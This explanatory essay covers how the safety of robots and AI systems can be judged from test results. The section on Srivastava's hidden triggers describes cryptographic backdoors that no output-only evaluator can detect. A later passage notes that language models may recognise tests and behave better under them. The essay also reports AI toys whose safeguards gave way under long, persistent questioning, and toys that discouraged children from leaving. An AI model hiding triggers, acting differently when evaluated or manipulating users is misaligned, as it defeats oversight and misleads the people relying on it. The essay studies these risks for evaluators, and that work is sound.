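If λ equals x, a failure has no effect on the next trial, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is larger than x, failures and successes both come in runs. For example, a robot might fail 3% of the time overall but have a 90% chance of failing again after each failure. Its failures would come in runs of ten on average, with more than 300 successes between them. It would have about a 38% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, compared with about 1 in 9,000 if the trials were independent.

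In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every trial has the same result as the first. The chance of a perfect record is then 1 − x, however many trials there are, so 300 successes are no stronger evidence than one. This is unlikely with a real robot, but something similar can happen if all the test situations are unusually easy or if the oracle can't detect the failure.

Salako and Zhao also studied how confident a sceptical evaluator should be after a long series of successes. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with the evaluator's beliefs and updates them as results come in. Their evaluator believes that the trials are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that each failure makes the next more likely. Where the evaluator's beliefs are vague, Salako and Zhao use the assumption that gives the least confidence in the system.

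At first, the evaluator's confidence grows with each success, much as it would if the trials were known to be independent. It then peaks and eventually falls towards zero, even if the robot never fails. This happens because almost any robot whose trials are independent will fail sooner or later, while a mediocre robot whose trials all have the same result can pass indefinitely. After enough successes, the robot is more likely to be the second kind.

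This result depends on assuming the worst and on assuming that the software isn't perfect. If the evaluator allows some chance that the software never fails, a perfect record has a better explanation. Salako and Zhao say that preliminary results for this case are much closer to the usual calculation. The result shows that an evaluator can't use successes alone to justify assuming that the trials are independent. It doesn't mean that anyone should trust a handover robot less because it has passed another hundred trials.

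Salako and Zhao's follow-up found that seeing a few failures can give more confidence than seeing none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in runs, while a record with no failures provides no evidence either way.

### A trigger that is rare in tests

So far, we have assumed that the robot fails at the same rate in tests as in ordinary use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies what happens if it doesn't. In his model, a system behaves safely except when a hidden trigger is present. The trigger doesn't have to be deliberate. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow, but whose owner lives somewhere snowy.

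For a handover robot, suppose that dim light makes the robot misjudge the person's grip and let go too early. The laboratory is nearly always bright, but people at home often ask for a drink in the evening. Srivastava's model uses these quantities:

- **ε** is the probability that the trigger is present in a test.
- **δ** is the probability that it is present in ordinary use, which is larger than ε.
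- **L** is the difference between the average harm with the trigger and without it, where harm ranges from 0 to 1. If the robot always drops the object with the trigger and never drops it otherwise, L is 1.
- **m** is the number of tests, each drawn independently from the test conditions.

The evaluator sees the test results and estimates the average harm in ordinary use. The error is the difference between this estimate and the true value. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, there is a system for which the average error is at least

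(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a safe system with one that has the trigger. The chance that none of the m tests includes the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. If none does, the two systems give the same outputs, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. But their true levels of harm differ by δL, so the estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof is slightly looser than this argument, so his formula has a 4 where a 2 would also work.

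Suppose the trigger is present in one test in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and half of ordinary handovers (δ = 0.5), with L = 1. After 100 tests, the formula gives (0.5/4) × 0.999^100, or about 0.11. The true harm is 0 for the safe robot and 0.5 for the other, so an average error of 0.11 is large. An evaluator who has seen no failures has a 90% chance of never having tested the robot in dim light.

A robot with this trigger has a 74% chance of passing all 300 handovers described earlier, and the evaluator would then conclude that its failure rate is below 1%. That is correct for the laboratory, where the rate is 0.1%, but at home the robot would drop half the objects.

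To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the evaluator needs (1 − ε)^m to be at most 0.05. As with the zero-failure bound, this takes about 3/ε tests, or 3,000, which would last 150 hours at three minutes per handover. The evaluator would notice the trigger only if its effect were obvious, as Srivastava's model assumes. If the trigger caused a drop only one time in ten, the evaluator would need ten times as many tests.

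An evaluator who thought to test dim light could turn off the lamps. The 3,000 tests are needed to find a trigger by chance, when the evaluator has no idea what it might be.

### Choosing tests adaptively, and triggers with a secret key

Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. He assumes that the situations containing the trigger are scattered at random among all possible situations, so the earlier results don't help the evaluator find them. Each test then has probability ε of including the trigger, however the evaluator chooses it. The average error for the worst system is at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε).

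With the numbers above, this bound is only about 0.0002, because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in ordinary use as in tests. The result therefore shows that choosing tests cleverly doesn't help if the trigger follows no pattern, not that a clever evaluator will badly underestimate the danger. Dim light does follow a pattern, because a robot that fails in one dim room will probably fail in another.

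A third result uses cryptography to make the trigger common in ordinary use but practically impossible to find in tests. It relies on trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The system checks whether each input contains a valid code. Whoever controls the ordinary environment has the key and includes a valid code every time, so δ is 1. An evaluator with realistic computing power, no key and no separate way to calculate the function has almost no chance of distinguishing the system from a safe one.

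This requires someone to deliberately build the trigger and then supply the codes. It also depends on such functions existing, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. An evaluator who could calculate the function could make valid codes and find the trigger easily. In Srivastava's model, access to the system's internals can also get around these limits if it reveals the trigger reliably enough.

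All three results concern worst cases. They prove that some systems would defeat any output-only evaluator with a limited number of tests, but not that such systems are common. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The first result is the most relevant to an ordinary robot because it requires only a condition that is rare in the laboratory but common at home, with no secret key or malicious designer.

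### Finding out where a robot is safe

A buyer can't tell from a single failure rate which situations are dangerous. In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) instead try to find a set of situations in which the robot is almost always safe. They describe each situation with a list of measurements. For a handover, these might be the object's weight, the distance between the person's hand and the gripper, and the speed of each.

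Weng and colleagues give the simplest version of the definition in their paper on adversarial testing. A set of situations is "ε-almost safe" if it contains no failures, such as a dropped object, and a run that starts from a random situation in the set has a probability of at most ε of ever leaving it. Unlike the trigger rate in Srivastava's model, ε is a limit that the evaluator chooses. Leaving the set counts against the robot even if nothing bad happens, because the claim covers only situations inside the set.

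The evaluator also chooses β, the acceptable chance of approving a set that doesn't meet the definition. If N independent runs all stay inside the set, the evaluator can call it ε-almost safe with confidence 1 − β, as long as

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

This is the zero-failure bound again. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, it gives 299 runs. The method's real contribution is a way to find the set:

1. Begin with a large set of situations and divide it into small cells.
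2. Start a run from a randomly chosen cell.
3. If the run ends in a failure, remove the cells that led to it and reset the count of safe runs to zero.
4. If the run is safe but reaches a situation outside the set, add that situation and reset the count.
5. Otherwise, add one to the count, and stop when it reaches N.

*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) applied this to simulated walking robots, counting a fall as a failure. It used ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, which requires 342 safe runs in a row. For one controller of a humanoid called Digit, testing took 619 runs on average, including 116 that failed. Each run lasted at most ten seconds, so this much testing is manageable, at least in a simulator.

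The results contained details that a failure rate would have hidden. Two robots had safe sets of similar size but opposite weaknesses when they had to speed up or slow down suddenly. Another robot survived 100 trials in which it was pushed forwards or backwards with 40 newtons and from the left with 25 newtons. When the sideways push came from the right, it fell in 5 trials out of 10. The likely cause was a slight sideways drift of less than 5 centimetres in ten seconds of walking. A handover robot could similarly work better with people who reach with their right hand without anyone noticing.

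One controller coped when its target speed changed slowly or very quickly, but fell at frequencies in between. The method could miss such failures if its cells are too large, because it runs tests from the centre of each cell and assumes that the rest of the cell is similar. Smaller cells make this assumption safer, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. With ten steps per measurement, three measurements give 1,000 cells and six give a million.

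The 2021 study tested a simulated mobile robot that avoids collisions with another one. In the tests, the robot needed more room than its controller's mathematical safety description specified when the two were heading towards each other. The theory assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the robot updated its movements every tenth of a second. The team also made the other robot chase the first instead of behaving normally. They proved that both strategies eventually lead to the same safe set, provided that they include the same dangerous actions. A more aggressive strategy usually needs fewer runs to reach that set.

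For a handover robot, the final claim might be that it is almost safe with objects between 200 grams and 1 kilogram, if the person takes hold within five seconds. After 299 runs, all of them safe, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of runs from this set go wrong. But those failures could all involve the same kind of object. The robot might drop one particular glass every time, and the guarantee would then be of little use to someone who drinks from that glass every day.

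The stated confidence is probably also a little too high. The formula applies to a set that the evaluator fixes in advance, but the search tries many sets, and each one could pass by luck. Very unsafe sets usually fail within a few runs, so the effect may be small. To avoid it, an evaluator can test the final set once with fresh runs after the search.

People create a larger difficulty. Weng and colleagues assume that the tester controls everyone in the scenario and can see every relevant measurement, and that the robot's way of choosing actions stays the same. A simulated person can start each run with a hand exactly 20 centimetres from the cup, but a real person can only try to, and the tester can't measure how tired or distracted they are. The method treats such unmeasured differences as random variation, which is valid only if they vary in the same way in the home as in the tests.

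### Assumptions that outputs cannot establish

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, or related in some known way. A perfect record can't confirm this, because a robot whose failures come in long runs can also produce one. The evaluator has to justify the assumption from the design of the test: each person takes part only once, the robot restarts between trials, and the order of objects is random. A restart helps only if it clears the robot's memory, which it didn't for the toy panda that PIRG tested.

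The robot also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If the manufacturer installs a software update halfway through 300 trials, the evaluator has 150 trials of each version, and the limit for the new one is 2% instead of 1%. The evaluator might not know about the update. Comparing the two halves of the results won't reveal it if neither contains a failure, although measurements such as the time before release might.

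A robot's hardware can change without an update. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, adapted a standard test of positioning repeatability (how closely a robot returns to the same position) and ran it three times on each of two robots. An industrial arm's average displacement was 0.017 millimetres in every test, while a humanoid robot's average varied considerably between tests. Part of this variation may have come from using a procedure designed for arms, but the study also cites earlier work showing that real robots often drift over repeated movements. Results from a humanoid's first hundred handovers may therefore be poor predictors of how it performs on its thousandth.

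Finally, the test situations have to be a random sample of the situations in which people will use the robot. The test outputs can't show this, because they contain no information about users' homes. The evaluator needs separate evidence about who will use the robot, what they will ask it to carry and how dark their kitchens are.

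## Whether test results hold in ordinary use

Ordinary use of a robot differs from testing. Different people use the robot, and they use it for longer. It encounters situations that nobody tested, and its maker changes its software. In some cases, the evaluator tested only the language model inside the robot. The best evidence on these differences comes from talking toys and robotaxis, which already have many users.

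### Longer sessions

The length of the conversation mattered in both years of PIRG's toy tests. In 2025 the group tested Kumma (a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o), Miko 3 and a rocket from Curio in conversations about matches, pills, sex and other topics. All three did worse when a conversation lasted between ten minutes and an hour, according to a passage quoted in Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. An extract published by FlowingData (2025) describes one toy that discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers hadn't mentioned. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving when they said they had to go.

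According to KERO, the Alilo rabbit and the GoLabs panda, both sold for children as young as three, began the 2026 tests with the context that they were talking to a child. Both later lost that context and had sexually explicit conversations with the researchers. The rabbit's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, sooner than the panda's. The panda also listed ten places to find knives in a home and explained how to light a match, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

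An evaluator who asked either toy the same questions in five-minute sessions might well have passed it. Hundreds of these sessions wouldn't have helped, because none would have reached the twentieth minute.

Length alone may not weaken the safeguards, though. PIRG's researchers needed extended questioning to get past them, so their long conversations also involved persistent questioning. The safeguards might hold through twenty minutes of talk about dinosaurs. An evaluator could test this by asking the same question at minute 2 and minute 30, after either harmless conversation or persistent questioning. Each trial with the panda would need a new toy, since the panda can resume a conversation even a month later.

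Some makers changed their toys after the tests. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's 2025 report, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear. When PIRG retested the bear that December, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By 2026, Miko's robot no longer objected when a user left, and parents could switch off its chatbot and keep its games and stories. The Alilo rabbit failed for the second year in a row. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their online listings for the toys PIRG had flagged.

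Test results for a handover robot may not hold in a home, since a family is unlikely to recalibrate the robot's touch sensors as often as Marra and colleagues did.

### Different people

PIRG's researchers were adults looking for failures, and children playing with a toy are likely to find other ones. A University of Cambridge study published in March 2026 was the first to give a commercially available AI toy to a group of children and their parents and watch them play, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted on SoylentNews.

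The toy was Gabbo, also made by Curio. It didn't talk about drugs or tell the children that it loved them, but it was bad at taking turns in conversation, and the resulting misunderstandings stopped the children from getting on with their play. It was also designed to talk with one person, while children of that age usually want to play with others.

Conversely, none of the children in the study encountered a toy that tried to stop them leaving, but PIRG's adult testers did when they told a different Curio toy, "I want to leave." Neither group alone would have found both problems.

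Testing a robot's handovers only with adults who come to a laboratory one at a time, and who know they are in a study, won't show what happens when two children reach for the same cup.

### Waymo's crash record and the closed freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis have a very good safety record overall but a serious problem on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, the cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, calling Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

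Both can be true because the crash figures come from different roads and count different events. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* confirms that the figures up to June leave out freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone.

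Even if the comparison had included freeways, the average would have hidden the problem. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 closed-lane incidents in the company's recall filing, all between October 1 and November 9. None involved a collision. If all 11 had fallen within the comparison and each had injured someone, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

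The 82% figure describes how often something happens, while "Never enter an active construction zone" is a prohibition that a single car can violate.

Waymo knew that freeways would bring new problems. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when the company opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. A closed lane is a trigger like those in Srivastava's model, but testers can name it in advance and stage it on a test track.

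An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the good average. It found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. But the results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

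Human crash rates also vary by city and type of road. Waymo's research, reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Across 50 urban areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A robotaxi with the same fatal crash rate on both would therefore have a smaller advantage over human drivers on freeways. The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, so its record there is little evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a blizzard.

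### Software updates

Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and points out that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those 270 million miles. An update can introduce a fault or leave an existing one unfixed.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The company said a software update in November 2025 had dealt with the problem, but the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five later violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the company said the remedy was in place.

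Something similar happened with freeway closures. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that the company recalled 3,871 cars in June after at least 13 incidents on closed highways. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July, and the 11 new incidents began in October. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the California regulator, these incidents came after corrective actions.

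Testers need many trials to confirm that an update has fixed a rare fault. Suppose a robot drops one cup in 50, and its maker sends out a fix. If the fix does nothing, the robot has a 36% chance of handing over the next 50 cups without a drop. By the rule of three, the maker needs about 150 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the drop rate is now below one in 50. Those trials cover only the old fault, and the update may have caused a new one elsewhere.

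Makers can rerun a fixed set of simulated tests after every change. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes one such set at ANYbotics, which makes a four-legged inspection robot. Running many simulated robots in parallel cut the time for 400 scenarios from over four hours to less than ten minutes on one laptop. The company adopted the wider test framework as a required check before each release.

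The ANYbotics system gives engineers both the average share of robots that collide and the share of scenarios in which at least one robot collides. Suppose 20 robots attempt each of the 400 scenarios, and one robot collides in each of 40 scenarios. The average collision rate is 0.5%, but 10% of the scenarios have produced a collision. An engineer who looked only at the average could easily miss an update that caused rare failures in more scenarios.

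These tests use obstacles rather than people, and their results depend on the accuracy of the simulator. Similar tests for a robot that hands objects to people could use simulated receivers after every update, followed by fewer trials with real receivers. An outside evaluator can do this only if the maker announces its updates.

### Testing the language model instead of the robot

Testing only a robot's language model is faster than testing the whole robot, but the results may not apply to the whole robot. AI toys, for example, run on the same chatbots that adults use, with safeguards added by another company, as PIRG's R.J. Cross explains in WTKR's *New report warns parents about popular holiday toys*. A good result for the chatbot doesn't cover what that company added or left out.

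In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a more general argument against the common kind of safety test that describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model to judge it or say what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal.

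An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with information, memory and tools and turns its output into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that evaluators who use these questionnaires to predict an agent's behaviour make two assumptions. They assume that the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. The paper concentrates on the assumption about scaffolds and describes four differences that could make it false. For a handover robot, they might look like this:

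| Difference | Model answering a question | Robot built on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "The person is looking away. Do you let go?" | Camera images, forces and speech, with nothing to point out the person's gaze |
| Outputs | "No" | A series of commands to the arm and gripper |
| Interaction | One answer | Each movement affects what the person does next |
| Internal processing | No memory of earlier chats | Plans, stored notes and a record of earlier handovers |

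Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. They also become less reliable over long interactions, partly because they make more mistakes once their earlier replies contain errors. This might help explain the toys' late failures, although nobody has checked. In one study, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

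The puzzle result shows that a scaffold changes what a model can do, but not whether it changes what the model tends to do. A more relevant finding is that agents often carry out harmful requests that the same models refuse in a chat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Most of the evidence concerns software agents, but a robot's inputs and outputs are even less like written questions and answers. Their argument is weaker for a talking toy, because they accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

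One proposal is for evaluators to put the whole agent into realistic situations where it has a chance to misbehave, with precautions to prevent harm. Evaluators should also check that their test works by trying it on systems trained to have the dangerous tendency, much as engineers check software tests on mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberate faults. If the test catches the specially trained systems often enough, across various scaffolds and situations, it must be measuring something relevant.

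### A shared evaluation for social robots

Developers have to choose a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that they adapt to particular uses, before they have a robot to test. *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (Nichols, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) proposes that researchers build a shared evaluation for this purpose. Public rankings mostly reward skills such as programming and mathematics, and they don't limit how long a model can take to respond. But in conversation, people typically start speaking about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops, and a robot has at most about a second before the gap becomes noticeable.

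The proposal would score models on five things: conversation, user safety, staying in character as the particular robot, achieving the purpose of the interaction, and suitability for the audience. Models would go through three tiers of testing:

1. **Existing benchmarks**, run under the limits on speed and memory that the robot will have.
2. **Simulated conversations**, in which language models play the users and other language models judge the results.
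3. **Tests on the particular robot**, first by replaying the simulated conversations through its software and then with real people.

One proposal for tiered testing uses the example of Haru, a small tabletop robot that helps groups of Japanese high-school students practise English. The first tier would narrow down 30 to 40 candidate models. In the second, each remaining model would talk with three or four simulated students, one of whom stays silent, and judges would check whether the model draws that student in. One or two models would then be used in the classroom, and the researchers wouldn't change them during the study. This prevents a software update from spoiling the results, but the rule doesn't cover later use.

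This plan has no results yet. For tests on the robot itself, Nichols and colleagues found no public benchmark for character, purpose or audience. They also warn that AI judges tend to prefer their own text, and they treat the judges' scores as provisional.

The plan uses the kind of component test that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise, but mainly to discard weak candidates. The final choice still depends on tests of the whole robot. The remaining risk is that the early tiers discard a model that would have worked well in the classroom. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by occasionally testing a rejected model in the last tier.

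### Whether a model can recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that they are getting better at it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the result misleading. Their evidence concerns language models, and nobody appears to have shown the same effect in a robot yet. The worry is reasonable for a robot that runs on such a model, because a laboratory with cameras on tripods looks different from a kitchen.

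### Monitoring after release

Because no test can cover all of these differences, somebody has to keep monitoring the robot after its release. That includes recording how much the robot is used, because an accident count means little without it. In the United States, companies have to report crashes involving their automated vehicles but generally don't have to say how far the vehicles drove. The IIHS study started from 736 reported crashes involving several companies, yet it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. The maker of a handover robot would similarly need to record handovers as well as drops.

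Accident counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents. A monitor for a handover robot should record every time the gripper closes near a hand, whether or not it pinches anyone.

Trouble may even be detectable before it happens. MazraehKhatiri studied whether drones act visibly uncertain before they get into danger. His thesis defines "decision uncertainty" as a tendency to make inconsistent, unsteady or contradictory control decisions within a short time, such as swerving back and forth in front of an obstacle instead of flying around it.

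One researcher generated about 5,000 simulated drone flights past box-shaped obstacles, using a search that favoured scenarios in which repeated runs took different paths. Three people then viewed plots of two sets of flights, one of 189 and one of 542, and labelled each flight safe or unsafe and certain or uncertain. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle or took a risky path between 1 and 3 metres away. Uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with danger, and up to 89% of unsafe states followed unusual navigation patterns.

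The thesis then introduces an automatic monitor built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal flights, the network reconstructs normal control signals well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning. Up to 96% of the flights it flagged as uncertain were in fact uncertain, and some warnings came as much as 50 seconds before the danger.

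These numbers have three limitations. The same people judged safety and certainty from the same plots, so one judgement may have influenced the other. The thesis also lists crashing into an obstacle as a possible symptom of uncertainty, which builds some of the correlation into the definition. Finally, the 89% is the share of unsafe flights that had a warning, which can be high even if most warnings don't lead to danger. Suppose 10 flights in 100 are unsafe and 9 of them begin with hesitation, but 40 safe flights also include hesitation. Then 90% of unsafe flights have a warning, but only 9 of the 49 warnings precede danger.

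The monitor needs no access to the navigation software's internals, but it does read the drone's planned movements, which an onlooker can't see. A monitor limited to external behavior would have to work from the observed flight path.

Nobody has shown that the method works for handovers. A robot arm that stops and starts may be about to drop the cup, or it may be responding sensibly to a person who keeps changing their mind. To distinguish these cases, a monitor would have to record the person's movements as well as the robot's. Even a false alarm could be useful, because engineers could recreate the handover in simulation and turn it into a new test, as they do with flagged flights in MazraehKhatiri's framework.

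## What behaviour shows about the process behind it

When a robot arm hesitates during a handover, it may be following a cautious rule, or a remote operator may have lost the video feed for a second. The evaluator sees the same pause either way. The difference matters for predicting how the robot will behave in untested situations and for deciding who is responsible for a failure.

### Four ways to produce one sentence

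Suppose a man fumbles for his mug and the robot says, "Take your time, I've got it." The sentence may be a recording that plays two seconds after the arm extends. A rule may trigger it whenever the sensors detect a hand near the mug but no grip. A language model may have written it after receiving the camera images. Or a hidden operator may be watching through the robot's cameras and speaking for it, which is a form of teleoperation (remote control of a robot by a person).

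Each process tends to fail in its own way:

| Process | A likely failure | Who would have to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The robot says the sentence after the mug has hit the floor | Whoever wrote the sequence |
| Rule-based program | The robot stays silent because a long sleeve hides the man's hand | The engineers who wrote the rule or chose the sensor |
| Language model | The robot says it has the mug when it doesn't | The robot's maker, and perhaps the model's supplier |
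| Hidden operator | The robot stays silent because the operator is tired or has lost the connection | The operator's employer |

The indistinguishability condition means that hearing the sentence once can't rule out any of the four. Real robots also combine them. Mott and Williams point out in *Hidden Scarecrows* that many social robots are completely teleoperated, and that others may use a language model as one component of a larger system. They call such a component a "scarecrow".

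### What viewers assume

In an online study, Mott and Williams showed 200 people short videos of a robot refusing unethical commands, such as to help cheat on a shared circuit-building task or tamper with someone's payment information. The videos made it look as if the robot was hearing each command, reasoning about the consequences and composing a reply. The study was mainly about how well the refusals worked, but it ended with an open question about what else participants would want to know before judging such a robot in real life.

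Participants who saw the same videos made different assumptions about how the robot worked. Many assumed that it had learned from data, and wanted to know what the data contained. Many others assumed that a programmer had given it a set of rules or a database of replies, and asked about those. Some realised that it could be either.

These beliefs would lead people to expect different failures. People who don't know that a robot uses a language model may not watch for false statements, and people who don't know that it follows fixed rules may get annoyed when it ignores a change of subject. The study shows that viewers disagree, but Mott and Williams didn't ask about these beliefs directly or report how many people held each one. They also observe that participants treated learning from data and following instructions as the two main possibilities. Even in the sceptical answers they quote,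 no one suggests a hidden operator.

### Recognising a hidden operator

In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) propose a test of whether people can tell from a character's behaviour if a human is controlling it. A person spends one minute with the character, without speech, and then says whether a human was controlling it. An autonomous character passes if most people think it was teleoperated.

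In a first trial, 20 adults each met six characters on a large screen: a human, a robot, a penguin, a fish, a banana and a toilet. An operator controlled all six through face and body tracking, but the researchers told participants that every character was autonomous. Participants waved, danced, threw punches and tried to peel the banana. Afterwards, eight said they had suspected an operator behind at least one character, and nine thought all six were autonomous. One gave no clear answer, another's recording was damaged, and one person is unaccounted for.

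The human operator failed by the test's own standard. Four people suspected an operator behind the human character, the most for any character, and nobody suspected one behind the banana or the toilet. But the researchers had falsely told participants that no person controlled the characters, so the result partly measures how far people trust an experimenter. There was also no autonomous character for comparison, so the eight suspicious participants might have been just as suspicious of a program. And because the characters were on a screen, nobody could touch them or hand them anything.

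The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals. Some took a quick response as a sign of a human operator, while one took it as a sign of a program. Another thought the reaction times were too uniform to be human. Network faults caused some delays, so these judgements partly reflected the quality of the internet connection.

Delay is also becoming a weaker clue to whether a person is operating a robot. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* reports that in November 2026 the robot maker Unitree openly demonstrated humanoids copying their operators' punches and somersaults. The company claims a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds but doesn't say how it measured this. An operator's reaction time adds to that delay, but an autonomous robot also needs time to process what it sees.

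In 2022, Francesca Ciardo, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology tested whether people could recognise a human operator from timing alone. According to IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, two people took part at a time, each teamed with an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Coloured shapes appeared on a screen, and the person and the robot each pressed a button for their own colour. Sometimes the other participant, in a different room, controlled when the robot pressed its button. At other times a program controlled the timing, with reaction times that varied within the human range but didn't follow the typical human pattern.

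After 100 trials, participants guessed whether a person or a program had controlled the robot. Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that they were right about half the time when it was the program and more than half the time when it was a person. The team concluded that the programmed robot had passed a nonverbal Turing test.

"Passed" slightly overstates the result if Wells's description is right. People would then have answered "human" half the time with the program and more than half the time with a person, so their answers carried some information about which was which. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* instead reports that people guessed wrong more than half the time with the program. If so, they answered "human" more often than not in both conditions, and may simply have tended to say "human".

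A study can call artificial behaviour "indistinguishable" from human behaviour even when people tell the two apart fairly well. In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, people in virtual reality played a game of mirroring movements with either a human or an artificial partner, equally often. They mistook the artificial partner for a human in 26.9% of trials with that partner, and the human for an artificial partner in 25.8% of the others. The paper describes them as unable to distinguish the two reliably, but they were right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered "artificial" 2.8 times as often when the partner was artificial as when it was human.

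Even a perfect judge of human timing could be wrong about the process that produced it. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot moved its gaze according to recorded times of a person's key presses, so the timing was human even though nobody was responding to anything while the robot moved.

### Operators out of sight

Undisclosed operators also control robots at public events. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, written by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes two examples. At a technology conference, a speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug and it embraced him, while an operator out of the audience's view controlled every movement with a virtual-reality headset. At a robot race, two engineers steered a humanoid by keyboard and remote control while two more supported the frame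 that would catch it if it fell. The camera filmed only the robot. The account doesn't name the companies, so it is hard to check.

The best-known case is a Tesla event on 10 October 2024, where the company's Optimus robots danced, served guests and chatted with them. According to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), several news organisations later found that people had controlled much of this remotely. Investors and analysts criticised Tesla for presenting the robots as autonomous. An Nvidia executive replied that the remote control was impressive engineering, which may be true but doesn't address the criticism.

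Hidden human control of robots in demonstrations seems to be common. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which found that people frequently steer robots that appear autonomous on stage or in marketing videos. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers for a statement about autonomy. Three, all from one company, included a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had no statement, and one had no captions to check. None indicated when a person was steering. Without a label, viewers can't tell what the robot can do by itself, though a missing label isn't evidence of an operator.

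Some companies are open about using remote human operators. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that owners of 1X's NEO, a household humanoid, can schedule sessions in which an employee in California operates the robot and sees and hears the home through it. Buyers who know this can make an informed choice, and evaluators know to test autonomous and remote operation separately.

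A hidden operator can make a robot seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a handover robot would drop 5% of mugs by itself, but an operator watches every trial and prevents each drop. After 300 perfect handovers, the evaluator would put the failure rate below 1%. That estimate would be correct for the robot and operator together. If the company later gives each operator 20 robots to watch, the rate could rise towards 5% without any change to the robot.

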